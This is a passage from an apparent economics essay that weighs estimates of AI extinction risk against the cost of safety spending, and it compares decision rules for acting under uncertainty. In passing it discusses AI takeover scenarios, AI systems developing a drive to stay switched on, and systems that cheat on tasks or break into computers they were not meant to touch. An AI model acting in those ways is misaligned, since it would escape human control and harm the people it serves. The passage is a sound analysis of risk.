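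Tolerance is lowest when the danger keeps growing with consumption for as long as the economy grows. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a θ of 1.5, the planner in this case would never choose a takeover unless the link between consumption and risk was too weak to show up in their calculation.

### A tenth of consumption for a risk of 0.01%

Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. They conclude that even LeCun's estimate, the lowest in their list, would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. If this were right, the lower bound needed to justify very large spending would be tiny. But the calculation does not use his overall estimate. It makes these assumptions:

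- θ is 1.
- AI takes over for certain.
- p3 and p4 are each 1%, and the delayed extinction comes 50 years after the takeover.
- The payment removes the whole risk and continues forever.

With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 24.9% of consumption each year. The smallest share for any combination of growth and discount rates is 12%, which is the basis for the claim of "at least 10%".

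The calculation uses the 2% risk of extinction after a takeover (p3 and p4 combined), which is about 200 times LeCun's overall estimate of below 0.01%. His estimate is lower because the values chosen for him imply only a 0.5% chance of a takeover. Multiplying the expected loss by 0.5% reduces the payment from 24.9% of consumption to about 0.14%. The higher figure would be right if people could wait until a takeover was certain before paying for safety, but Growiec and Prettner argue that they have to solve the problem before the AI takes control.

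The 24.9% is also a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because the planner takes it from consumption that grows by 30% a year. It sets people back by slightly less than one year of growth. If consumption grew by 2% a year, the same sacrifice would set them back by about 14 years.

For the United States, 0.14% of consumption is about $27 billion a year, roughly 15 times the philanthropic spending on AI safety expected for 2026. Growiec and Prettner's broader conclusion, that the world spends too little, could therefore still hold after the correction. However, the planner would pay at most $27 billion a year to remove the whole risk, and at most $270 million to remove a hundredth of it.

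They present a θ of 1 as a cautious choice because, with higher values, the planner would give up almost everything. That is true in their model, but it is another result of valuing a year of life at hundreds of years of consumption. Setting θ to 1 doesn't make up for using a risk 200 times too high.

### Whether holding back is safe

In Jones's model and in Growiec and Prettner's, people can avoid the danger by doing without advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this may be wrong because some existing technologies are dangerous. If today's weapons and laboratories carry some risk of catastrophe every year, a society that stops developing keeps that risk forever. At 0.1% a year, its chance of surviving falls to half after about 700 years and keeps falling toward zero.

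Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a danger that depends on the current level of technology a state risk. The yearly risk may rise as technology advances and later fall as people develop better protection. In that case, faster progress improves the odds of survival, because humanity has to pass through every level to reach the safe ones and spends less time at each. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't change the odds.

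Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the risk should eventually fall. A rich society gains less from extra consumption than a poor one and has more to lose, so it is willing to give up a larger share of its income for safety. The yearly risk first rises with development and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after similar curves for inequality and pollution. In their model, long-run survival is possible only if θ is above 1. A high θ therefore supports stopping sooner in Jones's model, where further growth is worth little, but supports growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, where growth makes society willing to pay for safety.

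The effect is modest in their example. With θ set at 1.5 and the current risk at 0.1% a year, the probability of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, because the jump removes a decade in which the total risk would have been about 1.1%, and 65% of that is about 0.7%.

The argument is weaker for a transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology. If each step carries the same danger at any speed, speeding up makes no difference and only stopping helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's AI model in this category. If running several dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them one after another, speeding up raises the total risk, though stricter safety policy can offset this. The danger that a new AI has the wrong goals is at least partly a transition risk, so the result for state risks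 does not show that faster AI development is safer.

Their main result also applies when progress speeds up in every area, including safety. In one of their examples, there is a good chance of survival, but catastrophe becomes certain if dangerous technology speeds up while protection improves at its old pace. They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy, and caution that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

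According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model because it made consumption the source of the danger. If technology is the source, cutting consumption may do little to reduce the danger. In the 2024 version, the danger depends on both technology and how much consumption people give up for safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection. That version still assumes that giving up enough consumption can bring the risk close to zero. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

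Even a small risk of extinction without AI can considerably raise the tolerable risk from AI. Suppose that without AI humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, and that a friendly AI would end this danger. In Growiec and Prettner's case with a θ of 1.5, the tolerable risk then rises from 0.28% to about 3.5%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI could reduce other dangers, for example by designing vaccines, but they think it could also increase them by designing pathogens. They expect the risk from AI itself to be far larger than the risks it might remove.

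### A floor for holding back, a ceiling for going ahead

The case for safety spending needs a lower bound on the risk. For a decision about building AI, a lower bound above the tolerable risk justifies holding back, and an upper bound below it justifies going ahead.

Harford's article gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the probability of a billion deaths by 2030. That is no argument for safety spending, but it is the kind of bound needed to justify going ahead. If it applied to extinction and to the whole period of danger, it would be low enough to justify going ahead in every case in Jones's table, but not for Growiec and Prettner's planner with a θ of 1.5, who tolerates only 0.28%.

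Whether a lower bound is high enough also depends on the model's assumptions. A lower bound of 1% would justify holding back in Growiec and Prettner's model if θ is 1.5 or 2, but not in any of the cases in Jones's table. A lower bound of 10% would be enough in Jones's cases with 10% growth and a θ of 2 or 3, but not if AI also halves the death rate. Across Growiec and Prettner's results for θ between 1 and 2, the tolerable risk varies by more than four orders of magnitude. For someone who considers that whole range possible, no bound between 0.001% and 45% settles the question. Using a consistent value of life narrows the range to between 8% and 59%, but many published estimates of the risk fall within it.

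These models also treat the choice as final, although Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until further research can no longer reduce the risk. In that case, going ahead requires an upper bound on the risk that remains after the research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows what it would take to guarantee such a bound. In the paper, a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival country cannot overtake. Without protection, the most advanced model would exceed the risk limit by a factor of 57. To meet the limit, safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times within 30 months, which is the normal 18 months of development plus the 12-month delay.

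Gan estimates that this is possible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. An upper bound on the risk therefore depends on a lower bound on how well safety research works. One policy would let the company keep both promises, and the productivity it requires is at most 21% above that minimum. Under this policy, the company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

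If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the total risk over the period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. With a θ of 2, Jones's society would reject an 8% risk if AI brings only 10% growth, but would accept it if AI also halves the death rate.

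## What lower bounds on the probability can be defended

The $850 billion programme breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.25% if it removes a tenth of the risk. Jones's break-even probability is 0.24% in his own units and 2.4% in consistent ones. These thresholds are for the death of a whole population, in Jones's case within about ten years. Most published estimates of AI risk concern other outcomes or longer periods, so an estimate that looks well above a threshold can fall below it once converted to the same outcome and period.

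### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

Jones's main evidence that experts take the risk seriously is a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their estimates of the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With a limit of 100 years added, the median of 655 answers was again 5%. Another version asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median of its 661 answers was 10%. Losing control is only one of several ways to reach the outcome in the original question, so it can't be more likely than that outcome, and the change in wording seems to have doubled the median.

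The best-known lower figure comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events). Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. These numbers are still influential. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* relied on them in October 2026.

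The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall medians alongside forecasts from four leading AI models. The upper bound of 0.5% that Harford reported matches the models' figure for 2030.

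Growiec and Prettner also cite the prediction site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
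| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | The same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | The same | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | – | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | – | – | 3% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | – | – | About 3% |

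The 2026 panel's medians are lower than those of the 2022 experts, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contain different people.

### Matching the event and the period

The choice of event can change an estimate far more than disagreement between experts does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who on average saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (about 0.3% of a year's US GDP) or did comparable harm to something like democracy. The 21.5% therefore can't serve as a lower bound on the risk in Jones's model.

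An event that kills a tenth of the population is closer to extinction, the outcome the thresholds apply to, but it kills only a tenth as many people. To justify the same programme, its probability has to be ten times as high, or 2.5% instead of 0.25%.

The probability estimate and the threshold also need to cover the same period. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.05% a decade, which is a fifth of Jones's published threshold and a fiftieth of the consistent one, 2.4%. If the whole risk falls in a single decade, when AI becomes far more capable, the figure for that decade is 0.38%, which is enough for the published threshold but still far below the consistent one. Jones calls 1% a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades, but then uses it in his model as the risk over "the next decade or so". Halving it to 0.5% a decade would roughly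 halve the optimal spending in his model.

Some evidence suggests that the risk is concentrated. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction when they assumed that AI with human-level or transformative abilities would arrive by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such AI exists.

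However, the panel's risk estimates are spread quite evenly over time. They imply about 0.7% a decade until 2030, 0.85% a decade from then until 2050, and 0.6% a decade afterwards. The AI models' estimates are more concentrated, with nearly half of the century's risk falling between 2031 and 2050. These calculations are rough, because the median for one date may come from a different person than the median for another.

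The panel's figures imply a risk of about 0.8% that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036. How that compares with the thresholds depends on how many of these catastrophes kill everyone. In 2022, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio still holds, and the other catastrophes each kill exactly a tenth of the population, the expected number of deaths is the same as for a 0.26% chance of extinction. This is almost equal to the break-even point for the $850 billion programme and about a ninth of Jones's consistent threshold. If progress is rapid, the equivalent figure is 0.7%. These are middle estimates, and a lower bound must also be acceptable to people with lower estimates.

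### Two camps of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the danger. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

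The two camps also differ in what they know. Field asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned participants knew the least about such ideas, while the most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

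Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts should come first. This makes sense if people are unconcerned because they are unfamiliar with the concepts, but the cause may run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The sample is also small and self-selected. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from one fellowship programme.

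Still, the survey shows that safety researchers and academics disagree about whether people could stop a misbehaving AI, as well as about the probability of catastrophe. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics gave it 2.9. Someone who is sure that the off switch will work has no reason to accept even a cautious lower bound based on loss of control.

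### The lowest estimate and the lowest median

The simplest lower bound that everyone could accept is the lowest estimate any expert gives, but that is almost zero. Yann LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, and even at 0.01% the $850 billion programme returns only four cents on the dollar. The method is also statistically flawed, because asking more experts can lower the minimum but never raise it, even if most of the new experts give high estimates.

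The Lancet commission's conclusion has the same weakness. Natalia Kanem, one of its chairs, said that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI carry a "non-zero risk" of human extinction this century. Few people would dispute this, but a lower bound described only as above zero doesn't meet any of the thresholds.

The lowest group median gives a higher floor than the lowest individual estimate, since one person with an extreme view can't pull it down. But the result depends on who chooses the groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before it began, ten times that of the AI researchers, on a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had used. The paper suggests that people who chose to attend were unusually worried.

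Researchers can also select a group for its scepticism. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. If the sceptics count as a group, 0.12% replaces 0.38% as the lowest group median, and a still more sceptical group would produce a lower one.

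A median also doesn't reflect how high the answers above it are. If all 1,321 researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues are considered equally credible, the right number for an expected-value calculation is their mean of 16.2% rather than their median of 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Anyone who relies on the median in effect gives this minority less weight, and needs a reason to do so.

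### A floor at every step

Another approach is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and defend a lower bound on the probability of each. Growiec and Prettner use four steps: the arrival of transformative AI, a takeover, AI goals that conflict with human survival from the start, and a later failure to correct goals that were good at first. Their overall probability of catastrophe rises with each of the four probabilities, so replacing each with a lower bound gives a lower bound on the overall probability.

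The method is useful because evidence often bears on one step at a time. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities bear on when transformative AI will arrive, and measurements of cheating by AI bear, less directly, on what goals it will have. But using a cautious estimate at every step greatly reduces the total. Growiec and Prettner roughly reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38% by assuming a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 10% chance at each later step. Halving all four probabilities reduces the total to about 0.05%, an eighth of the original. If the lower bound for either arrival or takeover is zero, the lower bound for catastrophe is also zero.

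Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts about the four steps, so the lower bounds would have to come from argument. The bound for the takeover step looks hardest to defend. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 37% agreed that future systems will be tools without goals of their own. Respondents with either view may accept that powerful AI is coming and still see almost no chance of a takeover.

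Growiec and Prettner's "doom" can include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so a lower bound on its probability is not a lower bound on the probability that everyone dies. Pricing the loss in lives therefore also requires defending a minimum chance that the AI would kill people. But the four steps leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which can only raise the total probability.

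### Partial trust

The most promising argument for a floor doesn't require anyone to accept an alarming estimate, only to admit that it might be right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind a 5% estimate is sound, and that if it is sound, the risk really is 5%. Let w be this confidence, q the estimate, and m the person's average estimate if the reasoning is wrong. Their mean probability is:

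w × q + (1 − w) × m

A probability can't be negative, so m is at least zero and the mean is at least w × q. Here that is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. This holds even if the person is certain there is no danger when the reasoning fails.

Partial trust therefore sets a floor on the mean probability, not on the true risk, which the person may still think is probably zero.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the mean of a whole survey. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a probability of 10% or higher. Even if all the others had answered zero, the mean would be at least 4.1%. Someone who gave that figure a weight of one tenth, and put the remaining weight on a probability of zero, would still estimate about 0.4%.

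Each floor covers the same event and period as the estimate it is based on, which makes it weaker than it looks. The 5% estimate includes outcomes in which people survive and covers 100 years or more. Spread evenly over a century, the 0.5% floor is 0.05% a decade, the same as the superforecasters' figure. The table shows how confident we must be in an estimate for it alone to raise the mean above a threshold. The calculation counts every outcome as extinction, which strengthens the case for spending, and assumes no danger if the estimate is wrong, which weakens it.

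| Estimate | Risk in the coming decade | Confidence needed for 0.25% | Confidence needed for 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's figure of over 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 24% |
| AI researchers' median of 5%, all within the decade | 5% | 5% | 48% |
| The same, spread over 100 years | 0.5% | About 50% | Out of reach |
| Superforecasters' 0.38%, all within the decade | 0.38% | 66% | Out of reach |
| The same, spread evenly to 2100 | 0.05% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

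Someone with a middle position might have 10% confidence in an estimate of 10% and think that a quarter of this risk falls within the coming decade. Their lower bound for the decade would be 10% × 10% × 25%, or 0.25%, which is the break-even point of the $850 billion programme. To reach 2.4% with the same estimate and timing, they would need 96% confidence. A lower bound of a few tenths of a percent per decade therefore requires only modest trust in the people who are worried, while 2.4% requires largely agreeing with them.

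### Prophets and track records

A critic can object that this argument works for anyone with a frightening prediction. If a street preacher announces that the world will certainly end this decade, reaching the threshold takes only 0.25% confidence in him, a tenth of the confidence needed in Hubinger. The argument therefore seems to favor more extreme claims.

The reply is that confidence in a claim has to come from reasons or a record of being right, and should fall as the claim becomes more extreme without better support. If a thousand preachers have given dates for the end of the world and all were wrong, confidence in the next one should be at most about 1 in 1,000 unless he has new evidence. Even if he says doom is certain, his prediction then adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

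This use of past failures has a weakness. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so every such prediction that anyone has checked was bound to be wrong. Growiec and Prettner cite a similar caveat about Metaculus, whose users can safely predict survival because their scores won't matter if everybody dies. A fairer test uses predictions whose results people can see.

Such a record now exists for forecasts of the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments. The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

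This is a good reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% less weight than their general reputation suggests, particularly as many of them have since changed their minds about AI. In the panel's first round, their most common prediction was that AI would be the technology of the decade, but by the eighth round, in 2026, it was that AI would be the technology of the century. Predicting how capable AI will become is only part of predicting whether it will kill people, though. Someone can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether people could shut a dangerous system down. Todd's results therefore support raising the lower bound on the probability that powerful AI will arrive, but they provide little evidence about the later steps.

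A researcher worried about AI catastrophe can point to systems that cheat on tasks or break into computers they were not supposed to touch, and can explain how a more capable system might do the same on a larger scale. A street preacher predicting the end of the world has nothing comparable. This difference justifies more confidence in the researcher's warning, but it doesn't determine whether to put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 10% or 50%.

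### Company motives

Some critics think that the people giving the warnings benefit from sounding alarming. In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) suggests that the heads of AI companies say their products could do immense harm because they want public subsidies, protection from lawsuits, and excited investors before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. He argues that they would shut their companies down if they believed their own warnings, as a fertiliser company should if it found that its product caused cancer. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment.

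These are good reasons to put less trust in estimates from company leaders. They apply less to the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues or to the forecasting panels, since most people in both groups have no shares to sell. They also don't apply to everyone inside the companies. Anderson reports that one of Hubinger's colleagues, Jacob Coxon, resigned on the day of Hubinger's post, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives".

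The fertiliser comparison is also weaker than it looks, because closing one factory removes its product from the market. Growiec and Prettner describe AI development as a race in which no company can count on the others to stop. A company head who believed the warnings might therefore carry on, thinking that closing would only give a rival the lead. That reasoning may be a convenient excuse, but staying in business doesn't prove a warning insincere.

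Baker accepts that there is "some possibility" of AI leading to human extinction, though he thinks a nuclear war started by Donald Trump is far more likely. He also considers smaller disasters, such as an AI destroying a bank's records or taking over a city's traffic lights, more likely than extinction. The forecasters agree that smaller disasters are more likely. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

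### Whether the numbers mean anything

A deeper objection is that no figure for AI extinction risk means anything, whoever gives it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He finds all three unclear in the public debate. "AI" is too vague a term to identify a hazard, and phrases such as "similarly bad outcomes" leave open what people stand to lose. Nobody has established how AI would overcome a species as varied and resilient as humanity.

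In Benthall's best example, the direct hazard is an engineered virus, and biologists rather than AI researchers would have to judge whether one could kill everyone. If such a virus is possible, someone might invent it later without AI's help, so AI would only have brought the danger forward. In that case, public health measures might be a better use of the money than work on AI.

Forecasters face the same problem when they divide the risk among its causes. For a world of rapid progress, the 2026 panel's median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others considered the dangers that don't depend on AI substantial. A lower bound on the probability of catastrophes that involve AI may therefore be much higher than one on catastrophes that would not happen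 without it.

Asking precise questions addresses part of Benthall's complaint. The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years is a definite event, and the panel's forecasts have dates. But a precise question doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament questioned the general public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after they changed the way they asked. Experts may be less affected by how a question is asked, but the doubled median in the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that it affects them too.

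Academic researchers express similar doubts about their own figures. Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody can check an estimate of extinction the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Growiec and Prettner add that there are no historical precedents or even close analogies to learn from.

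If we accept this objection, we must reject every lower bound based on surveys, even one that trusts the surveys only partly, because partial trust in a meaningless number is meaningless too. But we must also reject every upper bound. Someone who holds that no probability can be given for an AI catastrophe can't also say that the probability is below 0.25% and that the $850 billion programme therefore fails.

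## Decision rules when only a range is known

Averaging estimates of the risk requires a weight for each one, and some people think that no set of weights can be defended. They might agree only that the baseline risk is between 0.01% (roughly LeCun's estimate) and 10% (roughly Hubinger's). The $850 billion programme breaks even at 0.25%, which is inside that range. Sunstein writes in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that it may not be obvious what to do when a regulation's benefits exceed its costs at only some points in a range. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and he says that such problems did reach it, though rarely.

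Economists usually call this kind of deep uncertainty "ambiguity", and they have proposed several rules for making decisions under it.

### Six rules

Let W(a, p) be expected welfare if a government takes action a and the baseline risk is p. The government can either fund the programme or do nothing, and p can be any value in the range.

Averaging gives each p a weight and selects the action with the highest weighted average of W. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) traces expected value to a 1657 essay on games of chance by Christiaan Huygens. The modern case for it comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which proves that anyone whose choices satisfy certain plausible axioms acts as if they had a single probability for every event.

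Truman Bewley proposed the unanimity rule in 1986. Under this rule, a new action replaces the status quo only if it gives higher welfare at every p in the range. If the better action depends on p, the rule gives no ranking and the status quo stays.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility, which extends a worst-case rule from a 1950 book by the statistician Abraham Wald. It takes the lowest expected welfare that each action could give anywhere in the range, and selects the action for which this is highest:

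max over a of [min over p of W(a, p)]

Leonid Hurwicz thought a decision rule should count an action's best case as well as its worst. His rule scores each action by giving a weight k to its worst case and 1 − k to its best case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post from 2020, traces the rule to a discussion paper from February 1951. Hurwicz applied it to outcomes, but economists have since applied it to expected welfare over a range of probabilities, which is how it is used here.

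Savage proposed minimax regret, also in 1951. The regret of an action at a given p is the gap between its welfare and that of the best action available at that p. The rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of [max over p of (best W at p − W(a, p))]

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maxmin, although the two give the same choice only in special cases.

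The most recent of the six is the smooth ambiguity model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). It also gives each p a weight, but it averages φ(W) instead of expected welfare W, for an increasing function φ. If φ flattens as W rises, improvements count for more at the values of p where W is low. A straight-line φ gives ordinary averaging, and extreme curvature gives maxmin.

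### The rules applied to the programme

One unit here is the programme's cost, $850 billion. Losing the whole US population would cost 4,000 units. The programme removes a tenth of the probability p of that loss, so its net benefit is 400p − 1 units.

| Baseline risk | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it, including its cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 1.36 | −0.96 |
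| 0.3% | 12 | 11.8 | +0.2 |
| 10% | 400 | 361 | +39 |

With a range of 0.01% to 10%, the unanimity rule does not settle the choice, because the programme makes a net loss at 0.01% and a large net gain at 10%. Maxmin favours the programme. The worst case for both actions is a 10% risk, where the expected loss is 361 units with the programme and 400 without it. Minimax regret also favours it, because the maximum regret is 0.96 units for funding the programme and 39 for doing nothing.

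The net benefit rises in a straight line with p, so each rule amounts to choosing one probability from the range and comparing it with 0.25%.

| Rule | Probability to compare with 0.25% | Verdict for 0.01% to 10% | Verdict for 0.3% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The mean | Approve if all values are equally likely | Approve |
| Unanimity | The lowest | None, so the status quo stays | Approve |
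| Maxmin | The highest | Approve | Approve |
| Hurwicz's rule | A point set by the weight on the worst case | Approve if that weight is above 2.4% | Approve |
| Minimax regret | The midpoint | Approve | Approve |
| Smooth model | A mean tilted towards high values | Approve if all values are equally likely | Approve |

The average probability depends on how the values in the range are weighted. If every value between 0.01% and 10% is equally likely, the mean is 5%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that 0.01% to 0.1% gets as much weight as 1% to 10%, the mean is 1.4%. Both means are well above the break-even point.

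Minimax regret gives the same result as averaging with equal weights, because the midpoint of the range is also its mean. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same equivalence for a choice between a known status quo and one uncertain proposal.

In the smooth model, aversion to ambiguity strengthens the case for the programme. If someone thinks the risk must be either 0.01% or 10%, then with simple averaging they should approve the programme if they give 10% a weight of at least 2.4%. If φ(W) takes the standard form −(1/α) × exp(−αW), with α = 0.01, an extra dollar counts about 54 times as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 0.01%, and the weight needed falls to about 0.055%.

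### Doing nothing is also a gamble

Maxmin rejects the programme if an analyst applies it to net benefit instead of total welfare, because the programme's lowest net benefit is −0.96 and doing nothing scores zero. This comparison wrongly treats doing nothing as an option with a known value. Maxmin always keeps the status quo when its value is known and the proposal might turn out worse. But a country that does nothing about AI risk could face an expected loss anywhere from 0.4 to 400 units. The programme narrows that range, which is why cautious rules favour it.

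The rules also give poor results when applied to final outcomes instead of expected welfare. The worst outcome is that everyone dies, and the best is that everyone survives. Both can happen with or without the programme, but with it people have also paid $2,500 each. Wald's original rule and Hurwicz's would therefore reject any costly safety measure that left some chance of catastrophe, even one that cut the risk from 10% to 0.01%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this by comparing expected welfare at each probability.

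### Why a high enough floor settles the matter

With a range of 0.3% to 10%, all six rules support the programme, because each rule compares some probability from the range with 0.25%, and every probability in this range is higher.

One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that one should not choose a dominated action, and that the hard part is choosing among the actions that remain. If the risk is certainly above 0.25%, funding the programme dominates doing nothing. Anyone who accepts this lower bound and the other inputs can therefore reject doing nothing without first choosing a decision rule.

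A lower bound above the break-even probability is therefore enough to justify the spending under all six rules, but only unanimity requires it. Under maxmin, the spending is justified whenever the upper bound is above 0.25%, whatever the lower bound. Under minimax regret, the midpoint of the range must be above 0.25%, so if the lower bound is 0.01%, the upper bound must be above 0.49%.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince that person that it is wrong. Under their axioms, objectively rational choices follow the unanimity rule and subjectively rational choices follow maxmin, with the same range of probabilities for both. A government with a floor of 0.3% could convince any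 opponent who accepted its inputs that the programme was worth funding. With a range of 0.01% to 10%, it could still defend the funding, but an opponent who thought the risk was 0.01% would have no reason to agree.

The unanimity rule also makes the decision depend on what the government is already doing. If the programme were already running and closing it would still recover its full cost, the rule would keep it open until someone showed that the risk was below 0.25%. The same evidence would support funding in a country that already had the programme but not in one that didn't. Gilboa and Marinacci think that keeping the status quo may describe how organisations behave, but note that many consider it less than rational.

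### Problems with the ends of the range

Rules that avoid weights depend heavily on which probabilities are in the range. Including a street preacher's prediction that doom is certain barely changes the mean under averaging, but it raises the top of the range to 100% under maxmin. Anderson and Zachary (2022) make a general version of this criticism in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, arguing that in many cases planners who use these rules replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

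Anderson and Zachary also criticise worst-case rules for letting a single disaster scenario decide everything, even if the available actions barely affect it. Suppose a different $850 billion programme removed only 0.3% of the risk. It would gain 20 cents per dollar spent if the risk were 10%, but lose 88 cents per dollar if the risk were 1%. Maxmin, a worst-case rule, would support the programme because it considers only the 10% case. Minimax regret would reject it, because funding it could lose 88 cents per dollar while doing nothing could forgo only 20. When they simulated choices among three actions with random costs in two equally likely scenarios, minimax regret led to average costs about 4% lower than the worst-case rule did.

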